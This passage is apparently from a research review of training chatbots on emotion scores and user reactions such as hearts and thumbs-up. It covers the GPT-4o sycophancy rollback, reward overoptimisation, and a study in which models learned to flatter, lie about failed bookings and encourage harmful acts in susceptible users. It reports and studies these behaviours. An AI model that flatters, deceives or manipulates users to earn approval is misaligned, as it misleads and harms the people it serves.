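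After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator describes what the reply was trying to convey, checks it against the hidden intention, and writes out the character's thoughts and feelings. It then changes an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction and writes the character's next message to fit the new score. The character says goodbye happily if the score reaches 100 and breaks off the conversation if it gets very low. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

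Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 500 scenarios. They compared PPO, the algorithm used for the Affectively game agents, with GRPO, which here ran four conversations from each scenario and scored each one against the others, much as LUSTER does with single replies. They trained the model with each algorithm, both with and without an instruction to write out its thoughts before replying. In the table, the support test has 100 new scenarios, and the small-talk test uses the same kind of simulator for everyday chat.

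| | Support test | Small talk | Maths | Code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

Training with PPO and thinking cut the share of support conversations that ended with a score below 10 from 76% to 9%. Thinking helped under both PPO and GRPO, but much more under PPO. The ranking of the two algorithms is less certain, because GRPO with thinking reached the highest score, 83.8, on a sample of 30 test scenarios during training.

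The other abilities barely declined. Maths scores fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points, which could be due to chance on a 500-problem test, and code scores rose.

On the support test, the best version came close to much larger models of mid-2025, such as GPT-4o at 79.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82.4. In small talk it scored 62.1, while those two scored 80.9 and 83.3 respectively. Training had improved its small talk too, but it came close to the large models only in the kind of conversation it had practised.

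### In what sense the reward is verifiable

The method's full name is reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The phrase "verifiable rewards" comes from training on maths and code, where a program can check an answer without relying on anyone's impression, by comparing it with the known solution or running the code.

An emotion score cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Wang and colleagues call theirs verifiable because it is deterministic and each change comes with written reasons. Someone can therefore check that the simulator followed its procedure and read why the score rose, whereas most reward models output only a number. These checks do not show that the score matches how people would feel. The simulator could consistently give 80, with well-written reasons, to a conversation that would leave most people feeling patronised.

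The researchers also argue that the scores avoid the reward hacking that affects learned reward models. As evidence, they show that the best chatbot did not get its high scores simply by writing longer replies. This does not rule out other kinds of reward hacking, because DeepSeek-V3 is itself a neural network and a chatbot can learn which phrases raise its scores.

In half of the training scenarios, the simulated user's hidden intention was to get advice, an analysis of what happened, or help with self-reflection. Yet over training the chatbot used much more praise and empathy, while advice and analysis stayed rare, though the best version's advice did become more effective. Wang and colleagues interpret the change as a move to genuine empathy, but their own data suggest another explanation. They note that their standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply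 does not address the simulated user's goal. If so, the chatbot may have learned to encourage everyone because that worked with this simulator.

In 66 of the 500 scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. In another 57, the character wants praise for what they did. The reward in these cases depends on giving the character that agreement or praise, whether or not they deserve it. Even a perfectly realistic simulator would therefore train the chatbot to flatter some users.

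The support test can't detect either problem because it uses the same simulator design, DeepSeek model and eight hidden intentions as the training, with only the scenarios changed. The chatbot passes a test that relies on the same assumptions as its reward, as the racetrack designer did when the researchers scored it with its own affect model.

Chatbots' scores depend heavily on the simulator's instructions. Wang and colleagues made a harder simulator that must not reveal its hidden intention and responds positively only if the chatbot addresses it. The best chatbot's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 on this version. A chatbot trained on the harder simulator scored only 44.7 on the same test. The researchers think the harder simulator gave too little positive feedback early on for the chatbot to discover what worked. These scores don't show which simulator is more like a person.

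Wang and colleagues state that SAGE's emotion score correlates strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well one person feels understood by another. This supports the simulator only to the extent that people, not another language model, answered the questionnaire. A direct test would compare the simulator's scores with real people's reports on the same conversations.

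### Does warmth cost accuracy?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how chatbots treat someone who is both upset and wrong, which RLVER's maths and code tests don't measure. They used five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content the same, then each model was trained to imitate the rewritten replies. This is supervised learning with no emotion reward, so it tests the effect of a warm style, not of RLVER's training method.

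The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models label this a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

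General knowledge and maths scores hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. RLVER's stable maths and code scores are therefore weak evidence that its chatbot stayed accurate with distressed users.

To check whether the training process itself had lowered accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, also lowered accuracy, though less consistently. One reason may be that warmth in human writing often goes along with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns one learns some of the other. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. LUSTER's two rewards do this on a small scale, although its accuracy reward covers only bookings and searches.

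### A contrary finding

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused most of these declines. They were responding to the preprint of the Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which had tried cold training on only two models. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source as the Oxford study, about ten times as many as it had used, and trained three models on both the original replies and warm rewrites.

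Three of their question sets (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA) also appear in the Oxford study. Averaged over these sets and the three models, accuracy fell by 5.9 points after training on warm replies, close to the Oxford figure. But it fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies, without the added warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

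This seems to contradict the results for the cold models, which stayed accurate after training on similar data. Model size may explain part of the difference, since two of the three models in the new study have 8 billion parameters, while the cold models were Qwen with 32 billion, Llama with 70 billion and GPT-4o. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any retraining, especially on ten times as much data. The original replies may also have been worse than the rewrites in ways other than tone, because they came from whatever version of ChatGPT people were using at the time.

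The new study provides little evidence on whether warmth makes models agree with false beliefs. In its test of this, the untrained models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time, so their scores could hardly fall.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports part of the Oxford finding. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and wrote two sets of replies to the same questions. One was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for maths, firm ones for users who wanted agreement, and warm ones for emotional support. Most of the accuracy losses disappeared with both. But the models differed on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes at other times:

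| | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models became less honest when every training reply was warm, and all three did better when the tone depended on the task. The test has only 125 questions, so the gap for DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance, but the other two gaps are less likely to be. Both sets of replies answered the same questions, so a mismatch between training data and tests can't explain the difference. Rewarding a model for pleasing the user in every conversation pushes it towards constant warmth, because the reward gives it no reason to be firm with someone who would rather hear agreement.

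## Chat assistants trained on users' reactions

Companies with popular chat assistants have less need to simulate users, because real users react to replies constantly and for free. In 2025 Meta trained a version of its assistant on heart reactions. OpenAI trained a ChatGPT update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The people who talk to one version of these assistants also provide clicks that help train later versions.

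### What a heart or a thumbs-up reports

A click comes from the user, like a self-report, but nobody has asked the user how they feel. A thumbs-up is recorded as 1 in the training data whether the user clicked it because the reply fixed their spreadsheet, because it cheered them up, or because thanking the assistant seemed polite.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. A message without a heart counts as a 0, whether its reader was delighted, bored or furious. The hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave one as they ended a conversation.

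A click also reflects only what the user knows at that moment. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got advice from a flattering model trusted it more, rated its replies higher and were more likely to say they would use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the assistant made the user's value judgements or personal decisions. These conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. But conversations in which the user had apparently acted against their own values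 got a thumbs-up much less often than average, and the users often expressed regret. People seem to mark down the harm they notice, and someone who holds a false belief doesn't know it is false. The ratings cover whole conversations, though, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users staying active. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return, since people who already like the product will probably both give more hearts and come back.

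They then trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. They used a million conversations and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style. It also tended to give proper refusals low scores, because users seldom give them hearts.

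Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts. But nobody had trained those versions directly to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well under those conditions can stop doing so once a model is trained to maximize it.

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using three rewards. One reward model scored helpfulness, based on annotators' choices between pairs of replies, and another scored safety. Their weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The third reward, P[Love], had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second (9% of the total weight) and 0.3 in the third (23%). The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

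| | No Love reward | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is clear, with a margin of error of about 19% to 37%, but the 9.7% gain could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Both margins treat every message as independent, although one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

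Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Because helpfulness scores have no natural zero, the Bradley-Terry formula is a better guide to the size of the loss than these percentages. With a gap of 0.07, the helpfulness model gives the original's reply about a 52% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 0.25, about 56%. By that measure the average loss is modest, though the loss could be much larger for some requests.

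### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

At a Love weight of 0.3, the assistant sometimes said goodbye at every turn, mostly when the user had typed something unclear. Even at 0.1, it could end a conversation too soon. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

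In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, probably because people gave hearts when they were leaving anyway. P[Love] learned to associate hearts with farewells, and the assistant learned to produce farewells. The hearts were sincere, but the training wrongly treated everything in a message that got a heart as a reason for the heart.

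The live test could have a related weakness, because it counted hearts per message. Suppose every user gives one heart at the end of a conversation. If the assistant shortens the average conversation from ten messages to eight, hearts per message rise by 25%, even though users give no more hearts than before. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem.

The way the rewards were combined may have left the needless goodbyes without a penalty. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, and P[Love]'s prompts came from live traffic, so the helpfulness model may have scored few needless goodbyes in casual chat. Han and colleagues suggest giving the Love reward only to highly helpful replies.

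### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

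In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, published on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company calls this an early assessment. Neither post gives the reward weights or compares versions with and without the thumbs reward, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed.

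The posts also differ on how new the practice was. The first describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, while the second says this update introduced the thumbs reward. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks differently, such as to choose training examples. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

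OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though flattery was not on their list of things to check. In a small live test, users liked the new version, and the company trusted them over the testers. That test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the new reward also used, it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people too much.

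OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, give hands-on testing more weight and try some updates on volunteers first. It also said it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted for more. Neither post says that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

### How a second reward weakens the first

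An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can undo a check that used to work. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give either of two replies:

| | Main reward | User reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With a weight of w on the reaction and 1 − w on the main reward, the totals are

candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

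flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

The candid and flattering replies earn the same total reward at w = 0.4. Below that, training favours the candid reply, and above it the flattering one, even though the main reward for each reply has not changed.

A team can exceed this threshold without lowering any weight. Suppose it keeps the main reward's weight at 1 and adds the user's reaction with a weight of k. The flattering reply scores higher once k exceeds 2/3, which is 40% of the total weight of 5/3. Checking only the main reward's weight would not reveal the change.

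The same numbers can illustrate OpenAI's claim that the changes caused harm in combination. At w = 0.35, the candid reply still wins by 0.695 to 0.67. Suppose a memory feature then lets the model praise the user's own past work, which raises the reaction to flattery from 0.8 to 0.9. The flattering reply now scores 0.705 and wins. A team that tested each change separately would have approved both, because the candid reply still wins with the thumbs reward alone, and the memory feature makes no difference when only the main reward counts.

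### Was the model a flatterer already?

OpenAI's account implies that the earlier model also had some tendency to flatter, which the main reward limited. Researchers disagree about where that tendency comes from. A common explanation is training on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from Anthropic in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. It also cites conflicting results on whether models flatter before any such training.

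Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table compares the models' results on three tests just before and just after preference training. The first test measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and the third how much it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

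| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with an opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the flattery was already present after the models had learned to imitate example replies. OLMo's largest later increase on the opinion test, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

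These results make it harder to blame preference training in general, but they don't show that rewarding a model for users' thumbs ratings is harmless. The three models learned from prepared sets of paired replies, not from clicks in a live product, and they are much smaller than GPT-4o. Even a slight bias in a reward can also have a large effect if developers optimise hard for that reward.

If β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and b is the extra reward for agreeing with the user, the best policy changes the odds of agreement as follows:

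new odds = old odds × e^(b/β)

With invented values of b = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then makes the model more biased. It proposes a way to prevent training from increasing agreement with the user's position, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one training would otherwise have produced.

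### When a higher score stops meaning a better reply

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised replies against those smaller models, and then checked the results with the large one.

In one method, called best-of-n, the program writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward then followed a simple curve:

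true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures distance from the starting model. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and β no longer means the penalty strength. The true reward rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β. The smaller model's score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show when the true reward starts to fall. Larger reward models and more training data delay the decline.

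Meta later saw something similar in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 higher in more than 70% of comparisons, yet people engaged with it less than with its predecessor. Version 12 also used far more emoji. Emoji use fell again after the team changed its data and its instructions to annotators.

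Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in live chats only 50% to 51% of the time in the next three batches, no better than chance. Training on each new batch improved predictions for that batch. A company therefore has to keep collecting feedback on its latest model and updating the reward model, which makes training slow.

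Han and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite fit this pattern, because real hearts rose along with predicted ones. Judged by hearts alone, the assistant showed no sign of getting worse, but Meta also wanted it to be helpful and not keep saying goodbye.

### Harm aimed at a few users

An assistant that can tell its users apart can flatter some and not others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because repeated experiments on real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that its developer had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and training then made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely. The updated model was used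 in the next round.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
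| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded it. The researchers accepted that this was unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would prefer an honest answer. So they made only some users susceptible, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and gave good feedback to responsible replies.

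When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the rest properly. In one comparison, two users who differed mainly in character described nearly the same problem and got opposite advice. The targeting also appeared when the researchers used cues other than the word "gullible".

A simple calculation shows why a model can gain from targeting susceptible users even if they are only 2% of the total. Suppose a harmful, encouraging reply earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while a responsible reply earns the reverse. A model that can't tell the two groups apart averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 if it encourages everyone and 0.96 if it is always responsible. A model that can tell them apart earns 1 from both groups. The advantage of targeting is therefore 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, or twice the share of susceptible users, so it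 disappears only when there are none. Scoring each reply against other replies to the same user, as in the systems trained on simulated emotions, would not remove the advantage, because a susceptible user would still rate the harmful reply highest.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in examples of safe conversation, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, though the model scored better on standard safety tests. Second, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to go, a subtler tactic that the filter was more likely to miss.

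Public tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A developer would have to look for the behaviour in conversations like those in training, with different kinds of users.

Similar harm appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small Llama model. But language models simulated all the users, and the researchers call the set-up for risky actions unrealistic. They argue that the harm could still occur if only a small minority of real users resembled the simulated ones. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which training on human feedback led models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

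More recent evidence suggests that models adapt to the person even when they aren't rewarded for that person's clicks. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) gave 14 models messages that called for correction or caution. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This somewhat supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make flattery worse, but it doesn't show that training on real users' thumbs ratings would produce the deliberate-looking targeting seen in the simulations.

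### Preferences that the assistant can change

An assistant could change users' preferences as well as learn them, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. Micah Carroll, who led the manipulation study with Williams, has argued in other work with colleagues that training on human feedback can reward a system for changing preferences. They had already found such incentives in recommender systems.

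Suppose that one month of steady flattery changes how a user rates replies. The numbers are again invented.

| | Rating at first | Rating after a month of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Over two months, an assistant that stays candid earns a reward of 0.6 + 0.6γ, where γ is the discount factor, because the user's ratings don't change. One that flatters throughout earns 0.5 + 0.9γ, which is higher whenever γ is above 1/3. Flattery earns slightly less in the first month but makes the user easier to please in the second.

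Even perfectly honest ratings would not settle which assistant is better, because the answer depends on which of the user's preferences are counted. The candid assistant scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.5 under the user's original preferences, but they score 0.3 and 0.9 under the later ones. Counting only the original preferences would also rule out welcome changes, such as learning to value criticism, while counting the later ones would let the assistant set the standard by which it is judged.

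Training only for the present month (γ = 0) removes the incentive in this example, but it also rewards anything that pleases the user now and harms them later. OpenAI described its mistake in this way. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. They expect the problem to grow as such methods improve, and they doubt that any known remedy is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

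### The case for using reactions

Reactions have an advantage over all other labels in this field because they come from people using the product for their own purposes. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not match what ordinary users care about. Reactions also cost nothing and arrive in huge numbers, and as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

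Real use can also reveal mistakes in a reward based on annotators' judgments. Nie and colleagues saw in live conversations that their model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and they had to correct a reward model that favoured English replies to Hindi messages. After they collected new examples, the failure rate on a hard test fell from 75% to 1.5%.

Real users also differ from annotators in ways that a developer may not want to copy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of human choices between replies. For each set, they took the share of cases in which people chose the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

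| | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

When the person asking was wrong about a moral or personal matter, real users favoured the reply that took that person's side far more than annotators did. Part of the gap may come from differences in the datasets' questions and instructions. But users asking about their own quarrels have more reason to want support than annotators paid to judge the answer, so the personal stake that makes users' reactions authentic can also bias those reactions.

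Developers can use reactions without making them a direct reward. At Meta, Nie and colleagues tried using predictions of five user signals, including hearts, and kept two: whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to select replies as training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because the team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. In their report, which covers work up to September 2025, they call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

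This protects the reward from careless clicks, but the goal is still engagement, so a model can still learn to please people too much if that keeps them talking. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the company judged each version by how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests.

Other developers rely partly on written principles. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes examples generated from such principles, although human feedback remains central. They tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement. Selecting replies by the model's score neither increased nor decreased that behaviour much, whereas users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down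 ratings suggested a strong preference for it.

Han and colleagues also propose using P[Love] as a check before release, alongside separate tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. This optimises for the signal less strongly than training a model to earn hearts across thousands of replies. But choosing between finished versions by the reactions they get is still a form of optimisation, and OpenAI released its April update because the users who tried it had liked it.
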